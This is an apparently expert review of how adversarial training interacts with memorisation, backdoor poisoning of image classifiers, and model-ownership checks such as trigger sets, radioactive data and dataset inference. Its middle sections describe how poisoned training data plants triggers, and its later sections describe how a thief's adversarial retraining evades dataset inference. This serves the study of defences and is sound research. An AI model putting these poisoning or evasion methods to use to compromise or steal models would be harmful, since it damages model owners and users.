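Adversarial training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. Dong and colleagues tested this by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and adversarially training a WideResNet-28-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. No image's label could be predicted from the other images, so the network had to memorise the labels to fit them.

With TRADES, the network learned the random labels assigned to its training images. It predicted those labels for 99.8% of the clean images and for 99.6% under attack. With PGD training, the network did not learn them, and larger networks, other optimisers and a weaker attack did not help. PGD training did work when the researchers cut the perturbation budget to 1/255, but it failed at 2/255.

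Capacity cannot explain the difference, since TRADES trained the same architecture to fit the same labels. Dong and colleagues blame unstable gradients. Let L be the ordinary loss on an image and J the worst loss in the ball around it. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient of L with respect to the parameters by at most K·d. For two parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂, they proved that

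‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ + 2εK

The extra term arises because the worst point can differ between θ₁ and θ₂. Each worst point lies within ε of the image, so each can shift the gradient by up to εK. When θ₁ and θ₂ are almost the same, the first term on the right is close to zero but 2εK is not. A tiny update can therefore move the worst point elsewhere in the ball and abruptly change the direction of the next update. Images in a class with true labels push the network in a consistent direction, which can outweigh this instability, but random labels provide no such shared signal.

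TRADES avoids the problem at the start of training because its clean loss dominates. In the first 25 passes over the data, accuracy on clean training images rose while robust accuracy did not. The KL term grew only later, and it then spread each memorised label through the perturbation ball around its image.

The inequality is only an upper limit, so it does not show that PGD training must fail. In a more persuasive experiment, Dong and colleagues started with the clean loss alone and gradually shifted all the weight to the PGD loss. Training then succeeded on random labels, although using the PGD loss from the start had failed. The obstacle therefore lies in the early stages of training.

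The results at other budgets are mostly consistent with the distances between images. TRADES still fitted random labels at 16/255, close to the geometric limit. At 32/255 neither method came close to 100% robust accuracy on the training set, even with true labels. That budget requires differently labelled images to be at least 64 levels apart. Some images must be closer than that, but the average distance of about 120 levels suggests that most are not, so poor optimisation probably accounts for much of the shortfall. On house numbers, where a few randomly labelled images are nearly identical, TRADES learned most of the labels at 8/255 but did not reach 100%.

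### Clean labels are easier to keep than robust ones

When Dong and colleagues added other regularisers to TRADES, accuracy on the random labels stayed above 99% for clean images, but robust accuracy on the training set fell. Random cropping and flipping combined with weight decay lowered it from 99.6% to 69.6%, and dropout alone lowered it to 92.2%. Dong and colleagues concluded that none of these regularisers significantly affected TRADES's ability to memorise, but this is true only of clean images. For many images, the network kept the random label at the image itself, which is enough for an ownership check, but not throughout the ball around it.

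By three common measures, including the curvature of the loss around the inputs, some of the networks that memorised random labels were less complex than networks trained on true labels. A smooth loss around the training images is therefore poor evidence that a network has ignored planted labels.

A trigger set is also a tiny part of the training data, for example 100 images among 50,000, or 0.2%. Dong and colleagues report that PGD training failed when 80% of the labels were wrong. At lower noise rates, the network learned the regular patterns first and the wrong labels later. The collapse of PGD training on random labels is therefore weak evidence about whether it can learn a hundred exceptions to an otherwise orderly dataset.

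### Rare but correctly labelled examples

Ordinary datasets contain many images that a network has to memorise. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) identifies them with a memorisation value, which is the probability that a network gives a training image its dataset label when the image is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. For example, if a network calls a stop sign "frog" 98% of the time after training on the image with that label, and 10% of the time after training without the image, the value is 0.88. About 40% of CIFAR-100 training images have a value above 0.15, and the paper calls these "atypical".

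PGD training at 8/255 fitted almost all of the atypical training images. Clean accuracy on these images reached about 100% for both a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10, while robust accuracy reached about 80% and 100% respectively. On the corresponding atypical test images, clean accuracy rose only to about 40%, and robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout training.

The poor test results matter to someone who wants the model to recognise unusual plates or birds, but much less to an owner, who queries the same planted images that the network saw in training. The owner needs high accuracy on the training images, which the network had.

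Learning the atypical images also lowered accuracy on typical ones. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images when its training set contained no atypical images, but 85% and 44% when it contained all of them. Ordinary training did not have this effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. An adversarially trained network relies more on visible features, so memorising that plate can make it worse at telling plates from apples.

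They support this by measuring how far apart the network places typical images of different classes in its last hidden layer. The reported cosine distance fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as they added atypical images. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean that the classes had moved apart. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than this measurement.

Unlike the planted images, atypical images have correct labels. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise research that treats rare valid examples and mislabelled ones as the same thing. Memorising a rare bird helps a network recognise similar birds, whereas memorising a stop sign as a frog does not help it recognise any animal. A method that suppresses only harmful memorisation should therefore keep the bird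 and drop the sign. Xu and colleagues propose such a method, which tries to avoid fitting the atypical images that reduce accuracy on other classes.

### Robust overfitting

Memorisation can also reduce a network's robustness to attacks on new images. In long runs of adversarial training, networks often show robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. When Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 52.6% to 44.9% by the end of 200 passes through the training data. Clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8%.

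They attribute the decline to the labels. Standard training pushes the network to be fully certain of the given class at every point in the ball. That can be unreasonable for an ambiguous image near the decision boundary, where the right label for a perturbed copy might be 60% cat and 40% dog. Late in training, the network memorises these overconfident labels anyway.

Two observations support this account. Robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where a label is more likely to fit every point in the ball. The losses of two networks trained from different random initialisations also had a rank correlation of 0.85 across images, so some images seem to be difficult in themselves.

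To reduce the overfitting, Dong and colleagues kept a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalised large departures from it. With this penalty, robust accuracy peaked at 55.8% and was 54.8% at the end of training. Stopping training early is a simpler remedy.

Early stopping and the running-average penalty could both weaken a trigger set. In the experiments with partly random labels, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the wrong labels, so stopping at the peak may end training before the network has learned all the planted labels. The running average starts from predictions made before the network has learned the planted label, and the penalty then keeps the network close to those early predictions. Both effects would apply equally to a planted image far from all the others, so neither follows from the 2ε condition.

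### Patterns that many images share

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a model trained on poisoned data predict a chosen class when the pattern is added to any input. An attacker might put a small sticker on hundreds of training images and label them all "bird". Because the sticker appears many times with the same label, the network can learn it as a feature and use it to classify new photographs, unlike a planted stop sign, which is an isolated exception.

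In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to images from outside the target class and changes their labels to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the pattern only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training made clean-label attacks more successful. They put a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class, which on CIFAR-10 is half the class. After training, they added the sticker to test images and counted how often the network predicted the target class.

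| Dataset | Budget | Success after ordinary training | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made triggers more effective even when they were small or rare. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 31.1% of the time after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. When a larger sticker appeared on only 1% of the training images, its success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. Training that guarantees robustness through mathematical bounds, instead of attacking each image, also raised the success rate on digits, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

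Weng and colleagues explain the result with robust and non-robust features. An ordinary network can recognise a bird from many fragile patterns without relying much on the sticker. Adversarial training removes the fragile patterns, but the sticker remains a reliable sign of the target class because an attack of eight levels can't erase it. Maps of which pixels most affected the predictions show the adversarially trained network relying more on visible features.

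One of their triggers is hard for people to see but still robust to the attack used in adversarial training. It sets the blue value to zero in a small region, which can change that value by far more than the eight levels the attack is allowed. Adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

### Larger budgets and other attacks

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, called that finding incomplete because it left out the effect of the budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several triggers and attacks. One trigger was a 3×3-pixel checkerboard patch, added to correctly labelled images in 0.5% of the training set. Another was a cartoon image, blended faintly into whole photographs in 5% of the training set, with their labels changed.

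| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | ℓ∞, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | ℓ∞, 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Patch | worst-case shifts of pixel positions | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Patch | random shifts | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blended | ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blended | random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

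As the budget increased up to 12/255, the patch stayed at least as effective, which agrees with Weng and colleagues. The blended trigger was already almost useless at 4/255. Training with random changes instead gives similar clean accuracy but leaves each trigger far more effective, so the search for the worst case causes most of the triggers' loss of effectiveness here too.

A simple linear detector shows why a patch resists small changes better than a blend. Suppose a blended pattern moves all 3,072 colour values by six levels and the detector adds up these movements. The pattern raises the score by 18,432. An attacker who can change each value by up to four levels can remove 12,288 of that, leaving 6,144, or a third. The same attacker can raise the score of an unmarked image by 12,288, so the detector can no longer separate marked from unmarked images. A patch that moves 27 values by 128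 levels raises the score by only 3,456, but the attacker can remove just 108 of that, so the patch keeps 97% of its effect.

A real blend changes some colour values more than others, because it replaces a fraction α of each value with the pattern's value. With α = 0.1, the largest changes could be about 25 levels, so a blended image could lie more than 2ε from its original when ε is four levels. By the 2ε condition, the network could still fit the changed label of every such training image. But any single value varies from one photograph to the next, so to recognise the pattern in new photographs, the network has to combine faint evidence from thousands of values, and an attack can weaken all of that evidence at once.

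Gao and colleagues combined ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 with shifts in pixel positions to cover both kinds of trigger. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, average trigger success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, one trigger, a blended random pattern, still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

### Triggers inside the ball

A trigger that changes each image by no more than ε is one of the perturbations that the network was trained to resist. It cannot change the prediction on an image where the network is robust, so its success rate on images from other classes cannot exceed the share of those images where the network is not robust.

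Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, tested such a trigger on handwritten digits. They drew an X in the top left corner, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and labelled the marked digits as the target class. Adversarial training also allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The figures below are for the target digit 0.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Trigger success, ordinary | Trigger success, adversarial | Training error, adversarial |
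|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% |

The error on the training set rose by almost exactly the share of poisoned examples. The network failed to fit the mislabelled digits but fit the rest, as the calculation predicts for a minority of examples whose labels conflict with those of their neighbours. Clean error on test digits rose from 2% to only 6%, even with the most poisoned dataset. With other target digits, the trigger never worked more than 6% of the time.

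Manoj and Blum point out that developers can also use the rising training error to detect poisoning. If the perturbations used in training include the trigger, a network cannot reach a low worst-case loss on a heavily poisoned dataset. The experiment is a favourable test of this idea, though, because digits are unusually easy to classify robustly and the networks made only two passes over the data, which left little time to memorise individual exceptions.

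Their theory also covers marks that lie away from the data. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate regions outside the real data that a type of classifier can label arbitrarily without making any errors on the data. For points on a line, suppose the true labels switch between two classes three times and the classifier can switch 11 times. Each extra region needs two switches, one to enter and one to leave, so the eight spare switches leave room for at least four regions. They proved that the kind of backdoor attack they study is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one for the marked images. Deep networks that can fit thousands of random labels evidently have plenty of spare capacity.

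### How far the distance rule holds

These results suggest that adversarial training stops the network from responding to marks inside the perturbation ball, but not to marks outside it. The claim about marks inside the ball holds where the network is robust. On digits, the worst-case test error in Manoj and Blum's experiment was between 9% and 19%, so a small trigger could work on few images. On CIFAR-10, many networks trained at 8/255 are robust on only about half of the test images, so a trigger inside the ball could still work on up to half of them.

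*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) resolves the same apparent contradiction between a small trigger and a robust model by requiring the model to withstand most small changes instead of all of them. In an image with thousands of values, a model can resist nearly every random change of a given size and still respond to one particular pattern. This robustness is much weaker than what adversarial training aims for.

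The second half of the rule is less reliable, because a network can learn a mark that lies outside the ball but does not always do so. PGD training fails on fully random labels even though there is ample room to fit them, and the blended trigger can fail because its evidence is spread thinly.

The patch that disappeared when training shifted pixel positions is easier to reconcile with the rule. It lies far outside the ℓ∞ ball, but it is a pattern of nine pixels, which an attack can scramble by moving pixels slightly. The "ball" has to include whatever changes the training uses, so a mark outside one kind of ball can be inside another.

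The patch's collapse between 12/255 and 16/255 remains unexplained. Its black and white squares can differ from the original pixels by more than 100 levels, so a budget of 16 should hardly affect it. The marked images already had correct labels, so the network could ignore the patch without contradicting any label. That makes the collapse possible but does not explain why it happened at that budget. Clean accuracy had also dropped to about 70%, a sign that the network was learning even the main task poorly.

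A network has more information for recognising a planted stop sign than for recognising any of these triggers, because it needs to recognise only one image and can use every colour value in it. However, no other image helps it learn the same label. Backdoor results therefore cannot establish how well a trigger set will survive adversarial training. They mainly show that the type of perturbation matters as much as its size.

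### When a known trigger stops working

A low success rate for the original trigger does not rule out other patterns that still work. Abad and colleagues argue that poisoned training creates a region in a network's internal representations that leads to the target class, and that many patterns can push an image into it. They applied several existing defences to poisoned networks after training. Even when the original trigger did no better than chance, other patterns found by optimisation still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

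Ordinary adversarial attacks can also push images towards a chosen class, so some of these patterns might have worked on a network without a backdoor. To check, Abad and colleagues measured whether each pattern shifted the representations in the same direction as the original trigger. Their defences repaired networks that had already learned the backdoor. Adversarial training from the start may prevent the region from forming, since the network in Manoj and Blum's experiment did not learn the backdoor labels.

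Adversarial training may also make a surviving backdoor easier to remove. Weng and colleagues tested a defence that reconstructs the likely trigger from a trained network and retrains the network to ignore it. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. Part of this difference may be due to the type of poisoning, because the poisoned images had changed labels in the ordinary network's training data but correct labels in the other's.

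## Ownership checks on adversarially trained models

When Szyller and Asokan planted a trigger set of 100 out-of-distribution images in adversarially trained networks, the networks reproduced 97% to 99% of the planted labels but became less robust to attacks. The size of this robustness loss is uncertain because the attack used to measure it was probably weak. Adversarial training also erased the signal from radioactive data, a method that marks a dataset with very small changes. A third check, dataset inference, seemed unaffected, but later tests found that it can produce false accusations and miss adversarially trained copies.

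### Trigger sets

An owner checks a suspect model by sending it the images in a trigger set and counting how many of the planted labels it returns. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes 11 published schemes that work this way and differ mainly in how they create the images and choose the labels.

Suppose a suspect model with ten classes matches 97 of 100 labels. To find how likely an unrelated model is to do so well by luck, the formula from *DAWN* adds up the probabilities of zero, one, two and three misses:

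P = Σ (from i = 0 to 3) of C(100, i) · 0.9ⁱ · 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ

| Misses | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 1 | 100 × 0.9 × 10⁻⁹⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁹⁸ |
| 2 | 4,950 × 0.81 × 10⁻⁹⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹⁵ |
| 3 | 161,700 × 0.729 × 10⁻⁹⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹² |

The total is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹², almost all of it from the last row. Szyller and Asokan state this as a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹². The calculation holds even for a model that classifies every traffic sign as a "truck", because the owner drew the labels at random and only about one in ten of them will be "truck".

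### Radioactive data

Radioactive data marks a dataset instead of a model. Someone who sells a collection of photographs can use it to check whether a customer's model learned from them. Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few secret directions, called carriers, in the space of a network's representations.
2. Change some of the images very slightly so that their representations move along the carriers. The search for these changes resembles the search for an adversarial example, but the labels stay correct.
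3. Compare a suspect model's loss on each marked image with its loss on the unmarked original.

The signal is the average difference between the two losses:

signal = mean over marked images of [ L(f(x), y) − L(f(x_φ), y) ]

Here x is the original image and x_φ is the marked copy. If a model's average loss is 0.50 on the originals and 0.30 on the marked copies, the signal is 0.20. A model trained on the marked copies should have a lower loss on them than on the originals, so a positive signal is evidence that the model was trained on them. The published formula puts each difference inside an indicator function, which would count images instead of averaging losses, but the reported results are loss differences.

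Szyller and Asokan expected adversarial training to defeat this check because the marks resemble adversarial perturbations. A more specific reason is that if a mark is smaller than the perturbation budget, the original lies inside the ball around the marked copy. Adversarial training pushes the loss down everywhere in that ball, so the difference between the losses on the two versions shrinks towards zero. The signal can therefore vanish even if the model has learned a great deal from the marked photographs.

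### Dataset inference

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2021, plants nothing. It relies on the tendency of networks to place the decision boundary farther from images they trained on than from new ones. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, describe a version that needs only the suspect model's answers:

1. Take private images from the owner's training set and public images that the owner's model has not seen.
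2. For each image, pick a random direction and move along it in equal steps until the owner's model changes its prediction. Record the distance, and repeat in other directions to get a list of distances.
3. Train a small regression model to tell from these lists whether an image is private or public.
4. Measure the same kind of distances on the suspect model and score them with the regression model.
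5. Test whether the private images score higher than the public ones. If the p-value is low enough, declare the suspect model stolen; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference in scores at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Measuring 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries, but ten private images can be enough for the test to give a result.

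A linear classifier shows why the distances differ. Suppose each input contains a few values that depend on the label and D values of zero-mean noise with variance σ². The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and adds y·x for each of its m training examples. When it scores one of those examples, the example's noise is multiplied by the same noise already added to the weights, which raises the signed score by Dσ² on average. The noise in a new example is independent of the weights, so its average effect is zero.

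With D = 1,000 and σ = 0.25, the advantage is 62.5. But with m = 50,000, noise from the other examples gives each score a standard deviation of about 440, so one image provides almost no evidence. Averaging over 1,000 images would reduce the standard deviation to about 14, making the advantage easy to detect.

### How Szyller and Asokan tested the checks

The researchers combined each check with adversarial training and, separately, with differentially private training, which limits how much a model can depend on any one training example. They used three ten-class datasets. One of these, FashionMNIST, consists of small greyscale images of clothing in the same format as the MNIST handwritten digits.

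| Main dataset | Network | Trigger images | Perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | four-layer convolutional network | clothing | 0.25 |
| FashionMNIST | four-layer convolutional network | handwritten digits | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | traffic signs | 10/255 |

Every trigger set had 100 images, and the radioactive marks covered 10% of the training data. Szyller and Asokan trained each model with a single protection five times and each combination ten times, for a total of over 1,000 models. They trained the digit and clothing networks for 25 passes over the data without protection and 100 with it, and the CIFAR-10 networks for 100 and 200 passes respectively.

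They counted a pair of methods as conflicting if the combination crossed any of these thresholds:

- Clean accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points.
- The share of matching trigger labels fell by more than 30 points.
- The radioactive signal was below 0.01.
- The p-value for dataset inference was above 0.001.

They measured the falls against models that used only one of the two methods. They first tested whether the combination differed from the single method at all. If it did, they used an equivalence test to check whether the results ruled out a fall larger than the threshold.

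Their predictions and results for the six pairs were as follows.

| Pair | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger set, adversarial training | planted labels harder to learn; adversarial examples easier to find | labels learned; robust accuracy fell |
| Radioactive data, adversarial training | marks not learned; effect on robustness unclear | signal lost; robustness kept |
| Dataset inference, adversarial training | possible conflict, because the boundary moves | check still succeeded |
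| Trigger set, private training | conflict | most planted labels lost |
| Radioactive data, private training | signal reduced or lost | signal reduced but usable |
| Dataset inference, private training | possible conflict, because the boundary may differ | check still succeeded |

### Results with adversarial training

The table compares each method alone with the combination.

| Measure | Digits | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
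|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger labels matched, ordinary training | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Trigger labels matched, adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Robust accuracy with a trigger set | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| Radioactive signal, ordinary training | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| Radioactive signal, adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
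| Robust accuracy with radioactive data | 95% | 69% | 81% |

The regularisation did not harm the trigger sets, contrary to the main prediction. Their survival fits the 2ε condition, since a traffic sign is very far from any animal photograph in pixel space. Robust accuracy fell by 18 points on FashionMNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, which fits the second prediction, that planted images would make adversarial examples easier to find. On digits it fell by 7 points on average, below the threshold, but the standard deviation between runs was 9 points.

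These figures come from the protected models themselves. They show whether a model learned the mark, not whether a thief's copy would keep it.

The radioactive signal fell below the threshold of 0.01 on every dataset. Marking 20% or 35% of the images instead of 10% did not restore the signal, and it lowered clean accuracy. Dataset inference gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ on all three datasets.

Szyller and Asokan point out that different companies may use the conflicting methods. A data seller might use radioactive data while a training service plants a trigger set in the model. If the company that deploys the model then asks for adversarial training, the seller can no longer trace the data, and the customer may get a less robust model than expected. The seller and the training service would therefore need to disclose these incompatibilities in advance.

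### Attempts to remove the conflict

Szyller and Asokan first tried changing the perturbation budget. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.1 on FashionMNIST removed the conflict but left the network with little protection against larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the conflict remained at every budget they tried. Changing the budget had little effect on how many planted labels the networks learned.

Reducing the trigger set to 25 images improved robust accuracy but lowered the share of planted labels that the networks learned. Adversarial training and the ownership check still conflicted on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The probability of a chance match on CIFAR-10 rose from about 10⁻⁹² to 10⁻¹⁸, which is still far lower than an owner is likely to need, so the smaller set loses little useful evidence.

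They then applied adversarial training only to the main images, leaving the trigger images unaltered and using a separate optimiser for each set. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 65% to 69% and clean accuracy from 78% to 80%, but the share of trigger images whose predicted labels matched the assigned ones fell from 97% to 90%. Robust accuracy stayed at 51% on FashionMNIST, although it varied less between runs, and rose from 88% to 89% on digits.

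The four-point gain on CIFAR-10 is probably real, since the standard deviation across ten runs was only one point, but robust accuracy was still 13 points below that of adversarial training alone. Most of the loss therefore remains even when the network is not trained to be robust around the planted images.

Exempting the radioactive images also failed. On CIFAR-10 the signal rose only from 0.003 to 0.004, and on the other datasets it reached 0.002. The exempted images were ordinary photographs with tiny marks, so the smoothing the network learned from the other 90% of the data probably extended to them.

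### Contrast with differentially private training

A training procedure is differentially private if changing one training example barely changes the probability of any outcome. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set Q of possible models, the procedure A must satisfy

Pr[A(D) ∈ Q] ≤ eᵏ · Pr[A(D′) ∈ Q] + τ

Szyller and Asokan set the privacy parameters k and τ (usually written ε and δ) to k = 3, with τ = 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁶ for the other datasets. Their training algorithm, DP-SGD, limits the gradient from each example to a maximum length of 1 and adds random noise before updating the model's parameters.

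| Measure | Digits | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, private training alone | 98% | 86% | 38% |
| Trigger labels matched, private training | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Trigger labels matched, trigger set exempted | 97% | 99% | 67% |
| Radioactive signal, private training | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, private training erased the trigger set. The model matched 12 of 100 labels, and an unrelated model would match at least that many about 30% of the time. On the other two datasets, private training removed most of the planted labels, but 36 and 30 matches remained. By the *DAWN* formula, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹² for 36 and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for 30. These models failed Szyller and Asokan's test, but an owner who had set a lower pass mark in advance could still have identified them.

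The privacy guarantee alone does not explain such large losses. A model trained without a particular planted image should miss its random label about 90% of the time. With k = 3, eᵏ is about 20, so a model trained on the image must still miss the label at least 90%/20, or about 4.5%, of the time. The guarantee thus allows a match rate of up to about 95%. The limit on each gradient and the added noise restrict how well the model learns isolated examples much more than the guarantee requires.

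Radioactive data survived private training because thousands of marked images push the model in the same few directions, so the mark does not depend on any single image. Adversarial training instead preserved large, isolated differences and removed small ones that many images shared. Private training limits the influence of each example, while adversarial training limits the effect of small changes to the input, so calling both "strong regularisers" hides this difference.

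Exempting the trigger set worked much better with private training, restoring the planted labels completely on two datasets and mostly on CIFAR-10. Szyller and Asokan questioned whether the resulting models were still private. The privacy guarantee for the main data should still hold if the trigger images contain nothing private, because each extra update then uses only those images and the parameters the private algorithm has already produced. The guarantee would no longer cover the trigger images, but owners have little reason to keep images such as stock photographs private.

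### False accusations by dataset inference

Szyller and Asokan randomly split the CIFAR-10 training set into halves A and B. They treated A as the owner's private data and trained an independent model on B. Dataset inference flagged the independent model as stolen with a p-value of 10⁻¹², although none of that model's training images came from A.

The original evaluation did not reveal this problem because its "innocent" model was trained on the CIFAR-10 test images, which also served as the public images for the regression model. The regression model had therefore learned to treat the innocent model's training images as public. Szyller and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random splits, using ten private images for each check.

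| Model | CIFAR-10 score difference | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 score difference | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent model, other half of the data | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Model trained on the public images | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

At the 0.001 threshold, the independent CIFAR-100 model would not be falsely accused if the owner used ten images. But using more private images, up to 100, lowered the p-values for independent models, making false accusations more likely. On CIFAR-10, neither adding images from the independent model's data to the public set nor using a larger regression model prevented false accusations.

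Szyller and colleagues also calculated the risk for linear classifiers. If the owner accuses whenever the average difference in scores exceeds half its expected value, the probability of a false accusation is at least

1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, k is now the number of private images in the check, and D and m are the noise dimension and the training set size, as before. With D = 10 and m = 50,000, the probability is 49% for ten images and still 31% for 10,000. They kept D small because, under their assumptions about signal strength, a linear classifier with 1,000 noise values could be at most 62% accurate.

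This calculation shows that a few images may contain too little information, but it does not explain the experimental results. A properly calibrated test with too little information should usually be inconclusive, not return a p-value of 10⁻⁸. The independent CIFAR-10 model had seen neither the private nor the public images, yet the regression model scored the two groups very differently, for reasons that are still unknown.

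Two companies can easily have data from the same distribution, for example if they buy it from the same vendor. False accusations may also occur between models trained on very different data. In *Conflicts Between ML Security/Privacy Techniques*, a set of slides about their experiments, Szyller and Asokan report confident false accusations even between digit and clothing models when they combined dataset inference with other defences. The p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for adversarially trained models are therefore weak evidence that the check works on them, since a check that flags almost every model would give the same result.

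### Stolen models that dataset inference misses

Adversarial training can also help a thief escape the check. Szyller and colleagues considered a thief who steals the owner's whole training set and adversarially trains the same type of network on it, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. The score difference was 1.59 for the owner's model and 0.12 for the thief's on CIFAR-10, and 1.58 and 0.11 on CIFAR-100. The check was inconclusive for both datasets, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.43 respectively.

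The thief's model had a clean accuracy of 86% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92% for the owner's, and 60% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73%. A thief might accept this loss, especially if further training on other data could recover some of it. The owner also could not expose the copy by moving the images farther, since allowing 200 steps instead of 50 on CIFAR-10 gave a p-value of 0.16.

This seems to contradict Szyller and Asokan's finding that dataset inference and adversarial training do not conflict. The results probably differ because Szyller and Asokan adversarially trained the owner's model, so the regression model learned from distances in a robust network. In the later experiment, it learned from an ordinary network and was then applied to a robust one. An owner might get better results by training a second regression model on an adversarially trained copy, but that would not prevent false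 accusations.

### Doubts about the robustness results

The CIFAR-10 robust accuracy of 82% is too high to accept without checking. The best network on RobustBench is far larger than ResNet-20 and was trained with 300 million extra images, yet it reaches only 73.7% under AutoAttack at the smaller budget of 8/255. ResNet-20, which usually has only about 0.27 million parameters, should not come close to that at 10/255.

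Other figures also suggest that the test attack did very little. With radioactive data, Szyller and Asokan's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had 81% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The digit networks scored 94% on clean images and 95% on attacked ones. An effective attack should lower accuracy. The paper gives the test attack's perturbation budget but not its norm, step size or number of steps, so readers cannot tell why accuracy did not fall.

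The sources also give different figures for the clean accuracy of adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10. One table gives 88%, but two other tables in the extended version, as well as the Szyller and Asokan slides, give 82%. Szyller and Asokan's AAAI 2023 paper keeps the 88% figure and omits the column with the 82% figure.

The statistical tests suggest that Szyller and Asokan used a baseline of 88%. The combined networks had 78% clean accuracy, and the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.07 for a limit of ten points. A result so close to the borderline makes sense if accuracy fell from 88%, but not if it fell from 82%. Szyller and Asokan then raised the limit to 11 points, obtained a p-value of 0.002 and concluded that clean accuracy was not in conflict. For FashionMNIST, the same change lowered the p-value from 0.15 to 0.005. With the original limit, they had not ruled out a conflict in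 clean accuracy on either dataset.

The robust accuracy is implausibly high with either baseline. The attack fooled the network on only about 7% of the images it had classified correctly if clean accuracy was 88%, and on almost none if clean accuracy was 82%.

The training attack may have been weak as well. In Hou and Liu's experiments, a larger ResNet-18 had only 84.1% clean accuracy after training at 8/255, so 88% at 10/255 looks too high. A weak attack would matter for the trigger sets because planted labels might survive it more easily than a strong one. The digit results are less suspicious, and those networks learned 99% of the planted labels. Dong and colleagues also fitted random labels with TRADES, which is another reason to expect trigger sets to survive.

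The fall in robust accuracy is harder to interpret. It is much larger than the variation between runs, so planting the trigger sets had an effect. But accuracy under a weak attack can fall either because the network is less robust or because its gradients are easier to follow. For example, two networks that would both score 40% under a strong attack might score 82% and 65% under a weak one if the weak attack gets stuck more often on the first.

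Part of the fall may come from how Szyller and Asokan planted the images. Even with ordinary training, adding the trigger set lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 82%. Adi and colleagues also planted 100 images in a CIFAR-10 network but lost no clean accuracy. This difference suggests a problem with Szyller and Asokan's training recipe, which could have reduced robustness too.

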